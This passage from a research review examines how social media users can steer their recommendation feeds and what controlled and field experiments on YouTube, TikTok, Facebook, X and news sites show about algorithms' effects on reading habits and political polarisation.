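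In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) asked participants to describe their ideal feeds in writing, and the wish to give a respectable answer also affected some of them. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when others had to live through it. Another said, about choosing their news, "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules".

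Memory is an especially unreliable guide to whether feed controls work, because people notice when a topic they rejected comes back but never see the videos their rejection kept out. Researchers therefore need records of what a feed showed, preferably alongside a comparison group that didn't use the control.

### "Not interested" buttons on YouTube

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), the largest such test, studied YouTube's controls for the Mozilla Foundation, using data from 22,722 volunteers. As Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) explain in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, the volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on each recommended video. When someone clicked it, the extension pressed whichever of YouTube's own buttons the researchers had randomly assigned to that person.

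YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button reduced similar unwanted recommendations by 43%, and its "Dislike" button reduced them by 12%, according to Deccan Herald. Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reports an 11% reduction for "Not interested". DataEthics reports that 39.3% of the 2,757 people Mozilla surveyed felt the controls had no effect on their recommendations.

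Liu and colleagues got a very different result in August 2022. Each of their automated accounts watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as right-wing politics or opposition to religion, and then repeatedly used one of six methods to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" on the homepage worked best, removing an average of 88% of the unwanted recommendations there. None of the methods significantly reduced the number of suggestions on the topic beside a playing video.

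Both results could be right. The automated accounts only pressed the button repeatedly, whereas a real person may press it once and then watch something similar. If each press removed 11% of the remaining matching videos, removing 88% would take about 18 presses.

The studies also measured different things. Mozilla's researchers looked for videos similar to ones people had rejected, on any subject. Liu and colleagues counted videos from a fixed list of channels on one topic, which is a clearer but less realistic target.

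Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" button. Of those who had, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or about 46% of the whole sample. Users rated its effectiveness at an average of 3.42 out of 5 and thought that "Don't recommend channel" worked better. The results from automated accounts contradict that opinion, but Mozilla's data from real users support it.

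### A newer test on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's phone app with simulated Android devices. They used one account to signal interest in a topic, then copied its viewing history to several new accounts. TikTok recommended the topic about equally to the original and the copies, so the researchers could make each copy behave differently and attribute later differences in the feeds to that behaviour.

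In a test with cooking videos, each account went through 200 recommendations. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked every cooking video "Not Interested". The 4.75% share was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no history of watching cooking. The button worked well when accounts used it every time, but people have to open the share menu or press and hold the video to find it.

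The researchers then ran five tests on each of three topics. In the second half of each test, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. The researchers recorded a "relapse" if these accounts got significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | "Not Interested" beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
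| Cooking | 3 of 5 tests | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 tests | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 tests | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse isn't always a fault, since someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind and would be frustrated by a recommender that ignored this. A relapse is more worrying when someone trying to give up gambling watches a few betting videos in a weak moment. The button gave more lasting protection than skipping, with relapses in 5 of 15 tests compared with 11 of 15.

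Kaplan and colleagues caution that their results don't disprove users' complaints, since even a large reduction may be less than people expect. The TikTok users who gave Masood and colleagues their histories saw an average of 332 videos a day. If 4.75% of those were about cooking, a user would still see about 16 cooking videos a day and might well conclude the button didn't work. The simulated accounts were also more persistent than most people, and they showed no interest in another topic that could have replaced the unwanted one.

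Many users also try to steer TikTok by liking videos. Masood and colleagues examined more than 83,000 likes and found that the liked video was more similar to the ten videos before it than to the ten after it. A like therefore doesn't seem to bring an immediate run of similar videos. It may still have some effect, because TikTok might have moved away from the subject even faster without it.

### Topic lists and written instructions

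Topic settings let users state a preference in advance instead of using buttons to react to unwanted items one at a time. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people a list of topics based on their activity and lets them change it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, reports that Instagram first tested it for Reels in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and announced it for the main feed in June.

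In the Meta system described earlier, users liked videos matching their declared interests at a higher rate than other videos. This compares different videos seen by the same people, so it doesn't show how much such a setting improves anyone's feed. A direct test would randomly give some users the setting and ask everyone how satisfied they were with their feeds.

Topic lists also give users only rough control. One participant in El Malki and colleagues' study enjoyed an acquaintance's academic posts but not their frequent posts about football, and found blocking football words too imprecise. Another had muted 30 keywords to avoid politics but still saw political posts.

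Bonsai, a system built mainly at Princeton University, lets users of the social network Bluesky describe the feed they want in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules for what to include or leave out. The system gathers posts from those sources, uses a language model to score each one against the rules, and then orders them by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the user sets. The user can inspect and edit every stage.

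Fifteen people, most of them academics, used Bonsai to build 36 feeds over several weeks. They gave instructions to filter out or reduce some kind of content in 15 of the feeds. One participant said Bonsai showed them colleagues' posts about research but not those about politics. Another appreciated being able to like or reply to a post without worrying that the system would show them more posts like it.

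The researchers also had seven people check posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds against the users' instructions. They rated 70% of the posts relevant or better and 16% not relevant, and said the system should have excluded another 7%. At those rates, a feed of 35 posts would contain about eight that were irrelevant or that the user had asked not to see.

The effort such tools require may limit their appeal. Four participants put a lot of work into improving their feeds and thought it worthwhile, while five made few changes once a feed was good enough. Some struggled to put their tastes into words, including one who wanted a feed that matched their sense of humour. The study had no comparison group, and its volunteers were probably more willing to experiment than most social media users.

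### Ranking by chosen values

Users who can't list every unwelcome topic might still be able to say what matters to them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system that ranks posts by the same 19 values that the 2024 audit of X used. A language model scores how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The system then adds up the weighted scores, as X does with its predictions of users' actions.

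Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post about winning an award for charity work might score 4 for caring and 6 for achievement, for a total of 1. A post about helping a neighbour, with 3 for caring and 0 for achievement, would total 3 and rank higher.

In the first experiment, the researchers tested whether 141 X users could recognise a feed ranked by a value they held strongly. The users completed a questionnaire about their values, then compared two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts, one ranked by X and the other by one of their strongly held values. They correctly identified which feed expressed that value more in 76.1% of trials. Guessing would give 50%, so if people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised the feed about 52% of the time.

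In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider later identified their feed in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several. After the same correction for guessing, the recognition rates were about 45% and 23%. Users who choose detailed settings may therefore struggle to tell whether the system has followed them.

Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the average correlation between their settings and their answers to a values questionnaire was 0.39, so someone's values are only a moderate guide to what they want in a feed.

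Neither experiment tested whether people were more satisfied with the new feeds or would keep using them. The system also only reordered posts that X had already selected for the For You feed, so it couldn't add posts that X had left out.

### Feeds without profiling, by choice or by default

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act gives users in the European Union an alternative to adjusting a personalised feed. It requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. This requirement has applied to the first group of platforms since August 2023. The Act has separate rules on explaining how feeds work.

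The article doesn't require the alternative to be chronological. A video app could comply by showing everyone in a country the same popular videos. That feed could contain more unfamiliar topics than a personalised one, so the right to avoid profiling doesn't guarantee that users can avoid off-interest material.

Platforms can also leave the profiled feed as the default, so users have to find and select the alternative. The YouTube survey suggests that many won't, since nearly half of respondents hadn't heard of a button that appears on every homepage recommendation. Platforms have little commercial reason to advertise the option, because people tend to spend less time on chronological feeds.

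Australia's government is pursuing a stronger measure, making feeds chronological by default, which would also affect people who never open a settings menu. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reported on the move in September and suggested that other countries might use the results to judge whether the idea works.

The number of people who stay with a default is poor evidence of what they prefer, because many may not know they can change it. Regulators could learn more by requiring platforms to show both feeds to a random sample of users and ask them to choose, with neither preselected. Asking again a month later would show whether people still wanted the feed they had picked.

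## Controlled experiments with news and video recommenders

Researchers can test whether recommendations change opinions by building their own recommender, or changing a publisher's, and randomly assigning users to a version. In these experiments, changing the recommendations usually changed what people watched or read, but the effects on their opinions were mostly small or undetectable.

### A slanted version of YouTube

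*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a website that imitated YouTube. One covered gun control and three the minimum wage. In the first three, participants answered questions about the issue and returned a week later to watch a video the researchers selected. They then chose up to four more, each from a list of four real YouTube videos. Some participants got balanced lists, with two videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and two on the other. The rest got slanted lists, with three on the same side and one on the other. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

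The researchers divided participants into liberals, moderates and conservatives by their views on the issue. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with a randomly assigned one.

Slanted lists made liberals' choices 6 percentage points more liberal than balanced lists did, and conservatives' choices 12 points more conservative. They also increased watch time by 7.3 minutes among moderates who started with a liberal video in the third experiment, and reduced it by 4.9 minutes among moderates who started with a conservative video in the first.

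Opinions changed much less. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), only two comparisons showed a significant effect, both in the third experiment. Slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Nearly all the effects on trust in the media and affective polarisation were indistinguishable from zero.

The first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. A shift of 0.04 would occur if 16% of people moved one step to the right on every five-point question. The results therefore rule out large immediate effects from these lists, but the lists only modestly changed what people watched. Over four choices, a difference of 6 percentage points is about a quarter of a video per person, and 12 points is about half a video.

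The difference was small partly because each list followed the person's latest choice. Someone who picked one opposing video then got three more from that side. If people had chosen at random from slanted lists, the chance of picking a video from the starting side would have been 75% for the first choice, then 63%, 56% and 53%. These average 62%, only 12 points above the 50% expected from balanced lists. The experiments didn't test a feed that shows only one side.

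Changing which side the videos favoured had a clearer effect. Moderates given slanted lists ended up slightly more conservative if they started with a conservative video than if they started with a liberal one. The starting video made no discernible difference when the lists were balanced.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea on 1,032 people, who watched a fixed sequence of videos. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect on opinions than sequences that didn't. The researchers had to create the increasingly extreme sequences themselves, because YouTube's recommendations on the issue didn't become more extreme. None of the four experiments used recommendations based on a person's viewing history.

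### Personalised news in Germany and the United States

Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, used a recommender that took account of people's politics. They collected thousands of articles about migration from mainstream and partisan outlets, and asked people in each country to rate a sample. They sorted the raters into left, centre, right and politically uninterested groups. The recommender used the ratings to identify which articles each group liked.

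The main experiments involved 1,786 Germans and 1,306 Americans. In each of five rounds, participants saw six headlines with the first 50 words of each article, and chose one article to read. (One passage in the paper says that they read four articles.) The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three selections:

- **Narrow:** articles that the participant's own political group had liked.
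- **Balanced:** half from the participant's own group and half from the other groups.
- **Random:** articles chosen without regard to politics.

The two personalised versions also favoured articles similar to those the participant had already picked.

The researchers measured ideological polarisation as how far people's views on migration were from the neutral midpoint. The narrow selection increased it slightly in both countries compared with the random selection. The published coefficients imply an increase of about 0.19 SD for someone in the political centre and 0.11–0.12 SD for someone of average extremity. The narrow selection had no significant effect on affective polarisation in either country.

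Ludwig and colleagues conclude that the narrow selection polarised only moderates. However, the difference in effect between moderates and people with more extreme politics wasn't statistically significant. The significant coefficient is also the estimated effect for someone at zero on an extremity scale that starts at 1, so it doesn't establish a significant effect for any participant.

The balanced selection had no significant effect on ideological polarisation, but it reduced affective polarisation among moderate Germans. The coefficients imply a fall of about 5.5 points on a 100-point scale (0.25 SD) for someone in the centre and a rise of about 2 points for someone at either extreme. The American results showed no significant effect. Ludwig, Grote and colleagues (2023), in *Divided by the Algorithm?*, had earlier found limited effects on polarisation in an experiment with 750 people.

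### Offering variety and getting people to read it

People can skip the unfamiliar or opposing articles in a varied list, so what they read may be less varied than the list. Each participant read five articles, and Ludwig and colleagues counted how many of them the participant's own group had liked.

| Participants | Narrow selection | Balanced selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germans on the left | 2.84 | 2.82 | 1.22 |
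| Germans on the right | 2.49 | 1.34 | 1.01 |
| Americans on the left | 4.46 | 4.38 | 1.22 |
| Americans on the right | 4.84 | 2.04 | 1.72 |
| Politically uninterested Americans | 4.99 | 5.00 | 1.68 |

Only participants on the right read more varied articles with the balanced selection than with the narrow one. The researchers suggest that other participants cancelled out the extra variety by choosing articles that suited them.

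Readers' choices are unlikely to be the whole explanation. All the politically uninterested Americans with the balanced selection read five articles that their group had liked. If their group had disliked half the headlines, at least one person would almost certainly have picked one of those. The groups' favourites probably overlapped, so an article chosen to represent another group could also be one that the reader's own group liked. The balanced selection would then have offered less variety than its design suggests.

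This also makes the fall in affective polarisation in Germany harder to explain. With the balanced selection, most German participants read about as many articles favoured by their own group as they did with the narrow selection, and more than with the random one. Participants saw the openings of 30 articles, so the ones they didn't choose to read may have influenced them. The fall could also be due to chance.

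### Editors against algorithms

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, ran a much larger experiment on the website of a major German news outlet from December 2017 to May 2018. On randomly chosen visits, readers saw the homepage as the editors had arranged it. On the others, an algorithm filled the fourth position with an article from the category the reader seemed most likely to click on. It chose from about 80 articles the editors had already put on the homepage.

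Across all visits, the algorithm's choices got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editors'. But when the researchers compared each reader's visits under the two systems, the algorithm's choices got about 4% more. The results differ partly because about a fifth of the sample were people who visited only once. The algorithm had no data on these readers, and the second comparison leaves them out because they saw only one version.

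Editors did better than the algorithm for readers with up to three earlier visits, but the algorithm got 18.5% more clicks from readers with 50 earlier visits. The fourth place received only about 27 clicks per 1,000 visits, so a 4% increase in clicks there is roughly one extra click per 1,000 visits.

Editors also did better on days with surprising news, such as developments in Germany's coalition talks. For six days in January 2018, a coding error stopped the algorithm from receiving new data about readers, and its choices got 11% fewer clicks than the editors'. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), the published version of the study, estimates that the best combination of editors and algorithm could increase clicks by up to 13%.

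The 2021 version also measured whether personalisation narrowed people's reading. It used an index that economists apply to market concentration:

concentration = Σ (percentage of clicks in each category)²

The index is 10,000 if all of a reader's clicks are in one category, and lower if they are more evenly spread. The average was about 7,500, roughly the value for a reader with 85% of clicks in one category and 15% in another. Personalisation raised the index by 6% for clicks on the fourth place, which is like moving to a split of 88% and 12%.

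The average is high partly because anyone who clicks only once scores 10,000. The narrowing was greater among frequent visitors, as the feedback-loop models predict. Möller and colleagues had more favourable findings at a Dutch newspaper, but they measured what different methods would recommend, not what people clicked on.

Categories such as politics, sport and finance don't reveal viewpoints, so the German result doesn't show that readers saw fewer political opinions. Claussen, Peukert and Sen registered the trial reported in *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (2019) after it had ended, so the registration can't confirm which comparisons they had planned before seeing the data.

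*Study sheds light on how online news algorithms can skew your picture* (Dolan, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers paid 2,343 Americans to use a news app for 12 days. People viewed the app more favourably when it offered news matched to their politics, but this matching may have reduced their attention to high-quality mainstream sources.

### What news diversity is for

Whether narrower reading is a problem depends on what news is supposed to do in a democracy. One view is that a recommender should help people pursue their own interests, so it should offer only as much variety as they want. Another is that it should inform them as citizens by including important political news and the main viewpoints, even if they wouldn't have chosen them. Ludwig and colleagues explain that, in deliberative theory, people with different politics need to understand one another and compromise.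 A recommender designed for this purpose would deliberately include opposing views.

Each aim implies a different ranking. Suppose a left-leaning football fan opens an app that shows ten articles, in a country where the left and right have equal numbers of voters and the centre has fewer.

| Aim | Football | Left-leaning politics | Centrist politics | Right-leaning politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
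| Serve the reader's interests | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inform citizens | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Confront them with opposing views | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Each aim also has a different test of success. An experiment might measure satisfaction for the first, political knowledge for the second and tolerance for the third, and a recommender could succeed on one but fail on another.

Another choice is whether to vary the articles within each person's list or between different people's lists. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) notes that giving everyone the same varied set of articles maximises variety within each list but minimises differences between lists. It instead proposes looking for articles on subjects the person has just read about, but with a different political slant. *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) suggests showing opposing groups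 more moderate news, which might bring them closer without confronting either with the other's strongest views.

### A deliberately varied news app

In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues compared three ways of recommending news. For five weeks, people in Switzerland used a phone app that combined articles from several news outlets and hid their sources. One group got articles from across the political spectrum, with slightly more from the centre. Another got articles matching their own politics, and a control group got the newest articles first. The researchers estimated each article's politics from the views of the people who read and liked it.

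In this experiment, offering variety changed what people read. On scales running from −1 to +1, the average distance between a reader's politics and those of the articles they read was 0.43 in the diverse group, 0.35 in the control group and 0.21 in the narrow group. People in all three groups used the app about equally, found it about equally useful and didn't notice any difference in diversity.

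The diverse selection didn't increase political participation or a combined score for self-rated political knowledge, interest and confidence. Heitz and colleagues report that it was associated with greater tolerance of opposing views, especially among conservatives. They measured tolerance with one question about how far people could relate to opinions that differed from their own.

The published coefficients imply that, compared with the control group, tolerance in the diverse group was 1.44 points higher on a five-point scale for the most conservative users, 0.16 higher for those in the middle and 1.12 lower for the most liberal. The differences for the most conservative and most liberal users are implausibly large, since the standard deviation was only 0.72, and the diverse group had only 28 people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that diverse news makes people more tolerant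 overall.

The researchers recruited 265 people but analysed only the 151 who had used the app most, so differences between the groups in who kept using it could also have affected the results. They recommended articles to the diverse and narrow groups only after at least five people in the control group had read them, so the control group's news was fresher as well as differently ordered.

Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *It ain't easy*, tested two other features of democratic news design on 715 people by varying the amount of emotionally activating language in the news and the prominence of alternative voices. In a single session, more diverse news had at best very small effects on support for policies, tolerance and political participation. *It ain't easy* also found that extreme diversification may make users less satisfied, so a publisher that adopted it might lose readers.

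### How small an effect these experiments could detect

An experiment with too few people can easily miss a real effect. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest difference that a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations

The Swiss comparison of 28 people with 88 could reliably detect only differences of about 0.61 standard deviations (SD). With three equal groups, the German experiment on migration news could detect about 0.16 SD and the American one about 0.19 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers can make smaller effects detectable, while testing for differences between moderates and extremists requires more participants. An effect of 0.1 SD would be hard to see in any individual but could matter across an electorate, and detecting it takes about 1,570 people per group.

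Larger samples are hard to get. The researchers who built the YouTube-like site struggled to recruit people for such long sessions and thought they were nearing the limit of available participants. In their first two experiments, they also excluded about a third of recruits for taking part twice or not engaging with the site.

Brief messages can change opinions, so short exposure is a weaker objection than it may seem. The same researchers reviewed ten years of experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found that the median exposure to persuasive material was 101 seconds. In one of the studies, videos averaging 52 seconds affected views about immigration and welfare. A 23-minute session should therefore have revealed any strong immediate effect, but it can't show what months of slightly slanted recommendations would do. Small effects might accumulate, or they might fade as people see other news.

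The settings were also unusual. Ludwig and colleagues showed people only articles about migration, without images, comments or the names of news outlets. Paid participants may read an article they would normally scroll past, which could exaggerate the effect of a varied selection. They may also give the articles little attention, which could hide an effect. The German homepage experiment avoided these problems because its readers were using a real news site and didn't know about the test, but it measured clicks, not opinions. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) combined a familiar setting with questions about attitudes by adding news posts to some people's own social media feeds.

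## Field experiments that change people's actual social media feeds

Field experiments alter the feeds people already use, often for weeks or months, so they can detect effects that a single session on a researcher's website would miss. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Later experiments, mostly on X, found some small effects on attitudes.

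### Chronological feeds and fewer reshares in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta staff jointly ran experiments on consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. The academics took no payment and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication. Andrew Guess of Princeton University was lead author on two of the resulting papers, which *Science* published in July 2023, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

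One experiment gave people chronological feeds, which many users say they prefer. The researchers hypothesised that this would reduce polarisation over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People used the platforms less and the political content they saw changed substantially, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

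People also saw more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed. The researchers counted a post as untrustworthy if its author had at least two reports against them. Such posts made up a 40.9% smaller share of Facebook's ranked feed than of the chronological feed.

The other experiment cut reshares, which are posts that users pass on from someone else. Guess and colleagues concluded that reshares increase the amount of political news people see but don't detectably affect their beliefs or opinions.

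### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested a common proposal for breaking up echo chambers. They first measured what American adults on Facebook saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of it from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from sources with the opposite leaning. About one in five users got more than 75% from like-minded sources.

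These figures classify posts by the politics of their source rather than their content. Facebook's software estimated each user's political leaning and rated pages and groups by their audiences, so a conservative friend's holiday photographs counted as like-minded content for a conservative. Only 6.9% of the posts the median user saw were about politics.

The experiment included 23,377 people and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of everything from like-minded sources, as far as it could without leaving some feeds almost empty.

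| Source of the posts people saw | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposite leaning | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

More of the replacement posts came from politically neutral or mixed sources than from the other side. People whose feeds were altered were more likely to react to each like-minded post they saw, which partly offset the change. The time they spent on Facebook didn't change significantly.

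The researchers found no significant effect on any of their eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, political extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects larger than 0.12 SD. None of 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with more extreme views, was significant either.

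The small amount of politics on Facebook may explain much of this. People in the control group saw an average of 267 posts a day. If 6.9% of those were political, they saw about 18 political posts a day. Cutting the like-minded share from 54% to 36% would then remove only about three like-minded political posts a day. People also got political information from television, friends and other websites.

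Nyhan and colleagues add that removing like-minded content might reduce polarisation less than adding it would increase polarisation. For ethical reasons, they tested only a reduction. Their experiment also couldn't undo the effects of participants' previous years of using Facebook.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, criticised the chronological-feed experiment because its comparison feed changed during the study. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original paper didn't report these changes.

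Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They argued that the emergency measures probably explained a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage. Readers unaware of these measures could conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

Suppose the emergency measures alone caused the 24% fall and took effect on election day, 3 November, so that they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. By a rough calculation, the ranked feed without them would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. If the measures had covered all 91 days, the ranked feed without them would have had about 22% less.

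This calculation mixes two definitions of "untrustworthy", because Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets while Guess and colleagues counted reports against the people posting. A surge in false claims after the election may also have hidden part of the measures' effect. The public doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but they did not mention in that caveat that the system had changed during the experiment.

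The criticism is weaker against the findings on attitudes. It means that the researchers compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked one, so they could have missed harm that Facebook's normal ranking does through misinformation. But the ranked feed was probably closer to normal for the first 40 days. In the experiment on like-minded sources, both groups had ranked feeds, so the emergency measures probably affected both.

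### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments removed or weakened a ranking system that people had used for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of adding one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could run their experiment without X's help. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

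Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last one. About 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one, so the study contained two experiments, one on switching the algorithm off and one on switching it on. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

| Feed before and during the experiment | Prioritised Republican issues | Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | Unfavourable to Zelensky |
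|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, then ranked | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked throughout | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Ranked, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. The other questions were about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

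Switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of views on policy and current news 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (margin of error 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index 0.02 SD in the same direction, which wasn't a significant change. The published figures imply a margin of error of about −0.03 to +0.06 for switching off, so the experiment rules out a 0.12 SD move back in a liberal direction. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or the party people identified with.

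The estimated effect of switching on the ranked feed comes from comparing only 580 people who moved to it with 626 who stayed on the chronological feed. The true effect could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to nearly twice as large. It seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unchanged, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The two feeds differed in ways that could produce such a shift. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for some participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the ranked feed and 26.7% of the chronological one, while posts from political activists made up 27.3% and 21.5%.

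### Whether newly followed accounts explain the difference

Gauthier and colleagues argue that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. For example, a user who switches from the chronological feed to the ranked one might see a conservative activist's posts and follow the activist. If the user later switches back, the activist's posts will still appear. Long-standing users of the ranked feed already follow such accounts, so they still see those accounts' posts after switching the algorithm off.

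The researchers could see which accounts 2,387 participants followed, including 556 who had started on the chronological feed. Among those 556, 11.7% of people moved to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The people who moved also followed more political activists, and that increase came entirely from conservative activists. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one made no significant difference to whom they followed.

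The researchers also looked at what people would have seen if they had gone back to the chronological feed. For those who had been switched to the ranked feed, the chronological feed would have contained 9 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts, an increase of 60%. This comparison used the browser extension, which only 599 people in the whole experiment ran at the end.

The survey answers also fit the explanation that the algorithm's effect builds up within weeks and then persists. After seven weeks, people who had moved to the ranked feed gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along.

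The experiment randomly assigned people's feeds but not the accounts they followed, so it can't establish how much of the change in opinions came from those accounts. People might keep a new opinion even if they never saw another post supporting it. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently to the algorithm, perhaps because they like more control. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences didn't remove the contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but couldn't account for unmeasured differences.

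A further experiment could switch the algorithm on for two random groups and, in one group, hide posts from newly followed accounts. If both groups' opinions shifted equally, those posts couldn't be the main cause.

The findings are from X in 2023, and the company has since replaced its ranking model. They still weaken a common interpretation of the 2020 results, that ranking has no political effect because removing it has none.

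### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a browser extension to move posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents up or down in people's feeds, and left the rest of X's ranking unchanged.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports that seeing hostile posts lower in the feed for ten days reduced affective polarisation by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. This experiment is better evidence about hostile content than a switch to a chronological feed, because the researchers changed the position of one kind of post, while a chronological feed changes many things at once. Ten days is too short to show whether the effect would last or grow.

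### Five alternative rankings over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether similar changes would work for longer and on more platforms. Its organisers invited researchers to propose new rankings, chose three with the help of expert judges and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these five rankings to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of randomly chosen Americans, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

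The rankings used language models and similar software to judge posts. One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or careful reasoning. Another did the same and also moved down insults, threats and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that broke stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced them with posts that supporters of both parties would probably find valuable, and the fifth added news.

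On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD (margin of error roughly 0.003 to 0.05). The index combined people's comfort with having friends from each party and their ratings of each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between their ratings of the two parties' voters averaged about 40 points and shrank by 1.5 points.

The researchers compare the 1.5-point change with the long-term rise in American polarisation, about 0.6 points a year, and describe it as reversing about two and a half years of that rise. The comparison makes the result sound firmer than it is, because the change on its own was significant only at the 10% level. People also seemed to feel slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own, but neither change was significant on its own.

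| Change to the feed | Polarisation (SD) | Experience index (SD) | Facebook, seconds a day | X, seconds a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts moved up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −18 | +9 |
| Constructive posts up, hostile posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −22* | +29* |
| Posts that break stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −27* | +21* |
| Posts with appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +4 | −30* |
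| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −23* | +11 |

\* Significant at the 5% level.

All five estimates were in the direction of lower polarisation, but only two were statistically significant. The differences between the estimates are small compared with their margins of error, so the results don't show that those two rankings worked better than the others.

### Time spent and worse experiences

In the main estimates, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The rise on X is about 19 seconds a day, roughly a tenth of the three minutes or so that participants averaged there on a computer.

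These averages may cover only the two rankings that reordered existing posts, rather than all five, because they match the figures the paper gives elsewhere for those two, apart from rounding. A simple average of all five estimates gives a rise of about 8 seconds a day on X and a fall of about 17 seconds on Facebook. The ranking designed to appeal to both parties was also an exception to the pattern, since it reduced time on X.

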